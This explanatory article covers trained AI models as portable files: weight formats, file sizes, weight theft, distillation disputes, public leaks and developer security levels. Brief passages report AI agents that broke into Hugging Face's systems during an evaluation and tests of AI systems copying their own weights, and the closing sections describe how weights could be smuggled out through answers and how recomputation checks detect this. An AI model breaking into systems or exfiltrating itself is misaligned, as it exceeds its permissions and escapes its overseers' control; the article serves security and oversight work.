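# Trained AI models as portable files: copying, tampering, versions and knowing which model is running

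## What a saved model contains

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. A training program sets the weights to random values, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The largest models that companies publish today have more than a trillion weights.

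During or after training, the developer can save the model's weights as a file. Anyone who has that file can copy it exactly, send it over a network, and run it or train it further on another machine with enough memory, without the developer's involvement. A thief can therefore take a copy of a model while its owner still has the original. A stranger can alter a model and distribute the altered copy under the old name, and someone using a model through a website cannot see which of several near-identical versions is answering. The extent of each problem depends on what the file contains.

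### A network of nine weights

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the two inputs by two weights of its own and adds the products. If the sum is negative, the unit passes on zero instead. The output unit multiplies the three hidden values by three more weights and adds. That makes nine weights, which sit in memory as two grids of numbers (programmers call such a grid a tensor):

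```
hidden:    0.5     -1
           2        0.125
          -0.875    1.5

output:    1   -0.5   2
```

For the input (1, 2), the hidden sums are −1.5, 2.25 and 2.125. The first becomes zero, so the output is −0.5 × 2.25 + 2 × 2.125 = 3.125.

To serialise this network is to turn it from objects in memory into a sequence of bytes that a program can store or send. Developers do it, as Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, explain, so that they need not retrain or rebuild a model every time they want to use it. One common format for the job is safetensors, from the company Hugging Face. According to the specification in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header follows, as readable text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position.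 Everything after it is raw numbers. For the small network the header would be:

```
{"hidden":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[3,2],"data_offsets":[0,24]},
"output":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[1,3],"data_offsets":[24,36]}}
```

Written on a single line, the header is 124 characters long. The nine weights take four bytes each, or 36 in total. The weight 0.5, for example, is stored as the bytes 00 00 00 3F. The whole file is 8 + 124 + 36 = 168 bytes long. The header takes up most of this file, but it is a negligible part of a large model's file.

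To load the file, a program reads the length, then the header, and splits the remaining bytes at the positions listed there. This recovers the same two grids, bit for bit, but not the whole network. The 168 bytes don't record that negative sums become zero, or that the "output" grid comes after the "hidden" one. That information is the architecture, the arrangement of units and operations that use the weights, and here it exists only in the loading program's code. With the right code, the input (1, 2) gives 3.125 again. Code that leaves out the zeroing rule loads the same file without any error but gives 1.625 for that input.

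A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training. If the developer saved the network after every hundred training steps, each file would be 168 bytes, with the same header but different weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, usually on much less data, would also change the weights and keep the file's layout.

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. Suppose the developer allows only sixteen values, spaced 0.5 apart from −4 to 3.5, so four bits can identify each one. Then 0.125 rounds to 0 and −0.875 to −1, while the other seven weights stay the same. The weights now take up 4.5 bytes instead of 36, and the output for (1, 2) changes from 3.125 to 3. Quantised versions of real models also differ from their originals by small errors, spread over billions of weights.

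People usually check whether two files are identical by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes. Comparing hashes tests the files directly but the models only indirectly. For example, the safetensors specification permits spaces at the end of the header, so adding four spaces there would change the small network's hash without changing any of its outputs.

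### Four things that people call "the model"

The weights and the architecture code are separate even in the largest models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its weights. A copy of its repository on Hugging Face has 118 files. The weights are in 96 numbered safetensors files, most of them about 17 GB. The repository also contains a 7 kB configuration file and several Python files of similar size, with names such as *configuration_kimi_k3.py*. According to the model card, a descriptive page that accompanies the files, the network has 93 layers, with 896 groups of weights (Moonshot calls them experts), and uses 16 of these groups for each piece of text.

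The code matters because two models with the same number of weights may need different programs. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, as did its predecessor. But *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Moonshot replaced some of the older model's full-attention layers with a sparser kind that needs less computation to process long texts. Code written for the older model will therefore not run the newer one correctly. The loading instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page turn on *trust_remote_code*, a setting that lets the user's machine run Python code from the repository.

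A third thing a saved model can contain is the training state, which is whatever a training run needs besides the weights to resume exactly where it stopped. Most of it belongs to the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights in response to measured errors, because common optimisers keep running averages of past adjustments for every weight. The rest is small and consists of a step count, the position in the training data and the state of the random number generator. A file called a "checkpoint" may or may not include enough to resume a run, because the term is used loosely. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), a "training checkpoint" in Google's TensorFlow framework stores only the values of the weights. Casey and colleagues list the current training state among the things that a file from PyTorch, another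 framework, can hold. Developers who publish a model normally leave the training state out, since nobody needs it to run the model.

Finally, the product people use adds other parts to the model. A chat service puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text. It may also use filters to block some requests and answers, and give the model tools such as web search or a place to run code. These additions change what the same weights can do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Kimi K3's model card reports a score of 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them. On ZeroBench, a test of visual puzzles, the score rises from 23 to 41 when the model can run Python. Filters can prevent a model from completing tasks. When Moonshot ran its own 80-task coding benchmark on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 tasks ended in refusals that Kimi K3's model card links to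 the OpenAI product's "cyber guard".

A model file always contains the weights. It may also contain the architecture, depending on the format, and the training state, if the developer chose to save it. The system prompt, filters and tools stay on the provider's servers. This matters for safety because every copy of the file includes any training to refuse dangerous requests, but not the external filters that block those requests.

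Some items are hard to class as part of the model or part of the product. A copy of the earlier Kimi K2.6 on Hugging Face includes a chat template, a 112-line file that specifies how a program should lay out a conversation as text before passing it to the network. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on conversations that include its own earlier reasoning, and instructs operators in the model card to pass that reasoning back at every turn. An operator who leaves it out is running the right weights in a different setup from the one Moonshot tested.

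Hugging Face is a model hub, a website that stores and distributes model files. Digregorio and colleagues put the number of models it holds at over 2.1 million. Open-weight models are usually contrasted with hosted models, which users reach over a network while the owner or a provider keeps the weights. According to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, downloadable weights allow people to run a model on their own machines and fine-tune it. Open-weight models can also be hosted. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that on the day Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights, seven providers already offered the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Most people who use an open-weight model of that size never handle its files, so they are in the same position as users of a closed model.

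### File formats

Digregorio and colleagues classify the formats of five widely used frameworks by how a file represents the model and by how much the file holds. A code-based format serialises the model's program objects directly, while a data-based format describes the structure declaratively, as named parts with settings. A self-contained format holds everything a single loading command needs to restore the model. Other formats store only the weights, or only a configuration, and need a separate definition of the model. Of these, only the weights-only formats are relevant here.

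The survey covers pickle, ONNX and Keras archives. It does not cover Safetensors or GGUF, so their places in the table come from applying the same definitions to their specifications.

| Format | Representation | Does the file restore the model by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, whole model | Code-based | Yes, unless the model uses custom classes |
| Pickle, PyTorch's weights-only mode | Code-based, with a restricted loader | No |
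| Safetensors | Data-based | No |
| GGUF | Data-based | Yes, if the loading program knows the architecture |
| ONNX | Data-based | Yes, for running the model |
| Keras archive | Data-based, but can embed code | Usually |

Pickle is the general-purpose serialiser of the programming language Python. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that a program executes to rebuild the saved object in memory. Some instructions call functions, so a hostile pickle file can run an attacker's program when someone opens it. PyTorch uses pickle whether it saves a whole model or only the weights, so a file can hold only numbers and still be in a code-based format. PyTorch's weights-only mode adds a loader that accepts only tensors and simple values.

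Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle. The file consists of a plain-text header and raw data, so loading it cannot run code, as PyTorch's *Safetensors* page also states. The specification caps the header at 100 MB and forbids gaps between the tensors, which leaves no room to hide a second file inside the first. The header also lists the position of each tensor, so each processor can read only the part it needs. Hugging Face reports that the time to load the language model BLOOM onto eight graphics processors fell from ten minutes to 45 seconds. The format does not check the numbers themselves, which may even be infinite or undefined. A safetensors file is safe to open, but it can hold a model with dangerous behaviour as easily as any other. The format also leaves out the architecture. Digregorio and colleagues object that weights-only formats merely shift the problem of trust,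 because the user must still get the architecture code from somewhere. The Python files in the Kimi repositories are an example of such code.

GGUF is the format of ggml, a software library for running models. According to its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, a single file is meant to contain all the information needed to load a model. The file opens with labelled fields for details such as the model's name, author, version and licence, and the weights follow. It supports about thirty number types, from 64-bit values down to types of between one and two bits, so people often use it for quantised copies. However, it gives only the name of the architecture, such as *llama* or *falcon*, and the loading program must already include code for that architecture. Digregorio and colleagues count the files of XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, as self-contained because every XGBoost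 model has the same fixed structure, which the library supplies. By that reasoning, a GGUF file is self-contained if the loading program supports its architecture, but a file for a newly invented architecture is not self-contained until the program includes code for it.

ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, solves the problem by writing out the calculation. An ONNX file contains the weights and a graph of operations drawn from a limited, predefined set. For the nine-weight network, it would record a multiplication by the first grid, a step that replaces negative values with zero, and a multiplication by the second grid. Any program that implements the standard operations, in any programming language, would then return 3.125 without the developer's code. Because the conversion discards the original program objects, ONNX is much better suited to running a model than to training it. The encoding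 also limits an ONNX file to 2 GB, so a larger model has to keep its weights in separate files.

An archive from the Keras framework is a ZIP file. Its main part is a text file that describes the layers and their settings, and it also holds the weights and the training configuration. The format is nominally self-contained and data-based, but Keras has a layer type, Lambda, that can wrap any Python expression. When a model uses one, the archive may contain compiled Python code among the settings. Digregorio and colleagues call the result a hybrid. The classification therefore depends partly on the individual file, and a file's extension is weak evidence of its contents.

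### How large the files are

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A trillion weights at 16 bits each, a usual precision for training and running large models, take 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). At 8 bits they take 1 TB, and at 4 bits 0.5 TB. Models of this size are no longer rare. The French company Mistral published one in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Willison (2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*) measured the repository of an earlier one, Kimi K2, at 958.52 GB for about a trillion weights. That is 7.7 bits per weight, close to 8-bit storage. Four months later Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that Willison (2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*) describes as natively 4-bit, which by the same calculation needs about half the space.

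A checkpoint from which training can resume is much larger. In a common setup the training program calculates with 16-bit weights, because that is fast, but also keeps a master copy at 32 bits. It needs the master copy because single adjustments are tiny. In one widely used 16-bit format the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing, and thousands of such adjustments would vanish one by one. The popular optimiser Adam stores two more 32-bit numbers per weight: a running average of the recent gradients (the gradient being the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error) and a running average of their squares. Per weight that makes

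2 (working copy) + 4 (master copy) + 4 (average) + 4 (average of squares) = 14 bytes.

For a trillion weights the checkpoint comes to 14 TB, seven times the 16-bit weights and 28 times the 4-bit ones.

| What the file holds | Bytes per weight | 1 trillion weights | 2.8 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 | 1 TB | 2.8 TB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 1.4 TB |
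| Resumable checkpoint, Adam | 14 | 14 TB | 39.2 TB |

The figure of 14 bytes depends on the setup. A developer can store the averages with fewer bits, or leave out the working copy and recreate it from the master copy, which brings the total down to 12 bytes. Other optimisers keep less data. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, which needs only one running average for most weights, so the total would be roughly 10 bytes by the same calculation.

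In late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 are the two highest-scoring large open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on Hugging Face on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). 问舟 gives the model's size as about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits, but these figures again come from multiplying the number of weights by the bits per weight, not from measurement. Kimi K3, which has the same number of weights, has a measured size of 1.56 TB, according to both Willison and the repository listing on Hugging Face.

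That is 11 per cent more than four bits per weight would give. Most of the surplus comes from Kimi K3's 4-bit number type, MXFP4, in which every block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor. These scaling factors add a quarter of a bit per weight, which brings the estimate to 1.49 TB. Parts of the network that Moonshot kept at higher precision probably account for the rest.

A single 2 TB home computer drive can hold the whole model. Running it is harder because the weights have to be in fast memory while the model works, and 问舟 points out that the consumer graphics cards in one machine have far too little even for the 4-bit version.

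## What a thief gains by copying a model file

The usual case for worrying about stolen weights is an argument with four premises:

1. A model file holds most of what its owner paid for in training.
2. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the loss.
3. Moving the copy to another machine is cheap.
4. Whoever has the copy can run it without the owner's consent or safeguards.

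If all four are true, a thief can get a model that cost its owner a hundred million dollars or more for the price of a break-in and some hardware. The research organisation RAND (2024) makes a version of this argument in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

### Testing the premises

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. To build an equal model from scratch, a competitor would need that much computing power, as well as the training data and the techniques. A thief with the file needs only the architecture and enough hardware to run the model. RAND suggests that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. This would only partly work for the nine-weight network, because the thief could work out the number of units from the file but not the zeroing rule.

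Running a model costs far less than training it. In 2024 RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the amount spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens.

Still, the file doesn't contain everything the money bought. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing power to train its V3 model, but that figure covers only the final run, not earlier research and experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, cites analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek published V3's weights, but if it had kept them private, a thief who took them would have gained the result of all that work without the machines or the staff who know which experiments failed. The thief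 also couldn't have resumed the original training run from the weights alone, because that takes the much larger training state.

The claim that the owner may not notice is harder to test. Copying a file leaves the original in place, but reading it can leave entries in access logs and sending it produces network traffic, so whether an owner notices depends on what the owner monitors. RAND counts the size of the largest models as an advantage for the defender, since terabytes leaving a building are easier to spot than a short document. But RAND also reports that most intrusions by the most skilled groups, often working for states, go undiscovered for years.

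The transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. A 1 TB file is 8 trillion bits. The table also includes the 14 TB checkpoint that a developer would need to resume training a model with a trillion weights.

| Connection speed | 1 TB file | 14 TB checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 130 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 13 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2 hours 13 minutes | 31 hours |
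| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 19 minutes |

These times assume that nothing else uses the connection. Data centres have links at the fast end of the table, so the transfer is no obstacle unless the owner limits it. A thief could also send the file slowly. Sending 1 TB evenly over 30 days takes about 3 Mbit/s, less than a high-definition video stream. This weakens RAND's point about size if the owner only watches for sudden peaks in traffic.

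Nothing in an ordinary model file contacts the owner or checks for permission, although a thief who takes an encrypted file also needs the key. The owner of a hosted model can read suspicious requests, filter them and close accounts, but can do none of this with a stolen copy. RAND concludes that running stolen weights "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". However, the thief also copies any refusal training, and has to remove it by further training.

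### Objections to the argument

Large models are expensive to run. A common type of data-centre graphics processor has 80 GB of memory, so a thief would need 20 of them just to hold the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3. RAND's estimate of half a cent applies to a busy server, where the processors handle many requests together and users share the cost. A thief with only a few requests would pay for hardware that sits mostly idle.

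This rules out most individuals, but not the companies and governments best able to steal a model. Seven providers offered Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, so suitable hardware is not rare. The cost of running the model mainly limits how many copies a thief can run at once. A government searching a rival's software for flaws could manage with a few copies, but a company trying to take the owner's customers would need its own data centres.

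A thief who copies only the weights doesn't get the system prompt, the tools or the software that lets a model work through long tasks. These additions can matter, since Kimi K3 scored much higher on hard tests with tools than without them. But this software is much easier to replace than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list such add-ons among techniques that are "relatively cheap and straightforward to implement", and warn that small teams could use them to get more out of publicly available models. The software can also leak separately. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its application for programmers, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

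A stronger objection is that a stolen model loses value as equivalent models become easier to train. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) reports that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a stolen model from scratch takes a quarter of the original computing power after 16 months and an eighth after two years. Open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, also improve, so a thief gains only the closed model's advantage over the best of them.

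A stolen model goes out of date, which may be decisive for a company that wants to sell access to it. This matters less to someone who wants to do damage, because a few weeks with a powerful model may be enough. In April 2026 Anthropic considered its Mythos model too sensitive for public release because of its cybersecurity abilities (Davies, 2026, *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report*). Anyone who had stolen its weights then would have had the model at a time when few defenders could use it to find and fix their own flaws. A thief could also use a stolen model to write code and training data for a successor, and so keep some of its value after the model itself is out of date.

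The argument holds best for an attacker who already has data centres and can use the model soon after the theft, and is weakest for an individual, or for a business that hopes to make money from one stolen model for years.

### Training on a model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, records its answers, and trains a weaker model on them until the weaker model's answers become similar. The stronger model's weights never leave the owner's servers. The weaker model keeps its own architecture and ends up with different weights, so comparing hashes would not connect the two. It mostly acquires the abilities that the prompts called for, and only imperfectly.

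RAND's 2024 report covers mimicry as well as copying, so it lists distillation among the ways to steal weights. But someone who has only a model's answers cannot work back to a complete copy of its weights. A thief who has the weights can distil from them privately, with no limit on prompts, and can record the probability the model gives to every possible next token as well as the text it produces.

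Developers also distil their own models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gives the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper. Academics use distillation in research too. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against the owner's terms. According to Fox News, Anthropic alleged that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April 2026 memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied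 such accusations.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusation so far in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. By their account, the companies spread requests over many providers, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

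Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and its reasoning model R1. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but only after the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download. These errors don't refute the general accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with its specifics.

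The agencies also call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The companies must have got most of their training data elsewhere, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. But a small amount of data can have a large effect late in training, when a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. The advisory mostly lists abilities of this kind, such as coding and step-by-step reasoning. Distillation could therefore explain much of the Chinese models' usefulness, even if it supplied little of their training data.

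Distillation is slower than stealing the weights and easier for the owner to notice, since every prompt passes through the owner's servers or a partner's. The agencies recommend watching for unusual usage and subtly altering the answers sent to suspicious accounts, so that the collected data is less useful. A stolen copy starts with the original's refusal training, but Anthropic argues, according to Fox News, that models made by large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep such protections.

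### Stealing know-how

Thieves can also steal the methods a company used to make a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights, which they define as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition includes ways to train a model, improve it after the main training run and run it more efficiently, but excludes raw data and the weights themselves. Axios gives the example of a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing trade secrets about AI.

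The RAND researchers write that a stolen weight file provides "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen technique provides a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who stole this method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. Using a stolen technique takes computing power, data and engineers, so know-how is worth much more to a rival developer than to a criminal group, unless the group can sell it.

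| | Stolen weights | Distillation | Stolen know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker collects | A file of up to several terabytes | Millions of answers | Anything from one idea to a large body of code |
| What the taker has afterwards | The same model | A different model with some of the same abilities | A better way to build or run models |
| What the taker still needs | Hardware to run it, and the architecture | A model to train, and hardware for training | Hardware, data and skilled staff |

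Know-how is also harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A weight file's size gives it some protection, but participants in the RAND researchers' workshop pointed out that someone could give away the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in a conversation at a party.

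People who study stolen weights can sometimes work out how the developer made the model. But someone who knows a company's entire training method still has to pay for a training run to get weights, and those weights would differ from the company's own because training involves random choices.

### Leaks that became public

In October 2022, an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, an American subscription service for writing stories and generating anime-style pictures. Files containing the company's software and image models soon appeared on the message board 4chan, and NovelAI confirmed the break-in within days. The main image model was a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model small enough to run on a home graphics card, so hardware costs deterred few people. Hobbyists ran the leaked model with free software and blended its weights into models of their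 own.

The next leak, of Meta's LLaMA, happened without a break-in. Meta announced this family of four language models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan. The four models had about 117 billion weights in total. At 16 bits per weight, that is some 235 GB, which takes about half an hour to transfer at 1 Gbit/s. Within days programmers had quantised the smallest model to 4 bits per weight and were running it on laptops. In June two US senators wrote to Meta to question how it had released LLaMA. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

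In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face as quantised GGUF files. Users suspected it came from the French company Mistral because its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He said it was an older model that Mistral had built by training Llama 2 further, and that the leaked copy carried a watermark. He did not demand its removal, but suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit Mistral. Only the quantised version had leaked, so users who converted the files back to 16 bits could not recover the precision lost in quantisation.

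In 2024, RAND counted one certain and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, referring to LLaMA and Miqu. In both cases, the files came from people to whom the owner had given access, so better protection of the owner's servers would not have helped. Both leaks became known because somebody published the files. A company or government that steals a model to gain an advantage has good reason to keep the theft secret, so these cases are weak evidence of how often such thefts happen.

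As of early December 2026, no leading AI company has publicly confirmed a theft of the weights of any of its most advanced closed models. In April 2026, members of an online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They could use the hosted model, but nothing in the account suggests that they obtained its file. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems. A month earlier, Anthropic had left documents describing an unreleased model in an unsecured data store (Nolan, 2026), but the model's weights were not exposed.

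The intruder may also be an AI system. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the agents responsible were built on its models and had behaved unexpectedly during an internal evaluation. Evaluators also test whether AI systems could copy their own weights to other machines. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that AI systems' success rate on its simplified versions of the necessary steps had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

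*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for stronger rules on sharing information, since companies can often keep such incidents private. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

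## How developers try to keep model files from leaving

Developers and their critics discuss protecting weights mostly in terms taken from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior employees of leading AI companies, and compiled 38 ways someone could steal weights. These range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the premises.

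The researchers also divided attackers into five grades by skill and resources. For each grade and method, they estimated how likely a single attempt was to succeed against an average technology company. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. RAND then defined five security levels (SL), one for each grade of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One measure it adds |
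|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Staff need a second proof of identity besides a password |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack at random | Weights stay on servers, never on employees' own devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
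| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights not in production use stay on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of protection at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting through any one layer, two layers cut the chance to 1 per cent and four to 0.01 per cent. These figures hold only if the layers fail separately, and an administrator with broad permissions may be able to switch off several at once. A forgotten copy on a less secure server would let a thief avoid all of them.

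The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Above that, some thought SL3 would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for data centres at that level.

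### What companies claim and what the law requires

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that weight security is a common element. The policies differ in which attackers they cover. In April 2026 Google DeepMind committed to a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this level as RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. RAND addresses those attackers at SL3, so Security Level 2+ covers the same attackers as SL3 but may not include all of its measures.

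Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), whose numbers don't match RAND's. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critic's review, equates the ASL-4 security standard in an earlier Anthropic policy with RAND's SL5. Anthropic's current models have ASL-3 protection. In its February 2026 risk report, the company says ASL-3 isn't meant to stop three kinds of attacker: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". It uses the last term for anyone with lasting access to systems that process the weights, or anyone who can request temporary access.

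*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading companies' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. This seems slightly generous to Anthropic, because RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees and Anthropic excludes the employees with the best opportunity to steal. But the company already has some measures that RAND requires only at SL4, such as letting staff computers run only approved programs. The paper also finds OpenAI's policy vague about which extra security measures its most dangerous models would get.

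Anthropic wrote that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop a determined state or sophisticated insiders, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's second risk report. Anthropic expects the task to get harder because companies are adding data centres run by many different providers, and because every measure that makes distillation or misuse of the hosted model harder makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic nevertheless names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry.

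The law requires less than SL4. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification, but the act sets no minimum standard. A theft of weights is a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could discover a theft that had injured no one and have no duty under that provision to report it. A June 2026 policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

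The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for the buildings and machines that house them. Neither law mentions RAND's levels. A voluntary code of practice under the act calls for companies to plan for insiders and non-state attackers. It exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from them.

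### Upload limits

A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an answer of 500 tokens takes up about 2 kB. A developer can therefore cap the amount of data that leaves the machines holding the weights and still let them answer questions. To make the theft of a 1 TB file last a year, the developer would have to set the cap at

1,000 GB ÷ 365 = 2.7 GB a day,

or a steady 0.25 Mbit/s. That still leaves room for about 1.4 million answers a day.

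Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 protections lists "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave. Anthropic enforces these limits in its network, whereas RAND recommends hardware limits for SL4. An intruder with administrator rights might be able to lift a software limit, but would need physical access to change one built into the equipment.

The cap has to apply to the total uploaded through all exits, since a thief could otherwise use several at once. A thief can also shrink the file. Quantising the model from 16 bits to 4 would cut the upload time from a year to three months, with some loss of quality. An upload limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the file out on a drive.

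A cap on outgoing data is hard to set for a popular service, because its normal traffic is so large. In February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day, which is 600 GB at six bytes per word. A daily cap below this figure would cut off customers. With a cap above it, an intruder who could replace all the answers with pieces of the model could send out a 1 TB file in less than two days. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some called them "an incredibly useful prevention tool", while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal use. Both groups may be right, because a research cluster that never serves the public can work under a tight cap, while a server that answers customers all day needs another defence.

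### Recomputing the answers

An intruder who controls a server running the model could hide parts of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes to detect this by recomputing a sample of the answers on a separate server that the intruder can't reach.

Recomputing works because a language model's randomness comes from a known source. For each position in an answer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore repeat the choice. In the proposed system, a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed, and the checking server draws a random sample from the log. The server scores each token by how likely a correct computation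 was to produce it, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

The recomputed answer doesn't always match the original exactly, even if nobody has interfered. Processors add long lists of numbers in varying order, and rounding makes (a + b) + c slightly different from a + (b + c). Occasionally this changes which token is chosen. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens could vary in this way, and the researchers model each of them as a choice between two candidates. An intruder who wants to stay undetected can manipulate only these choices.

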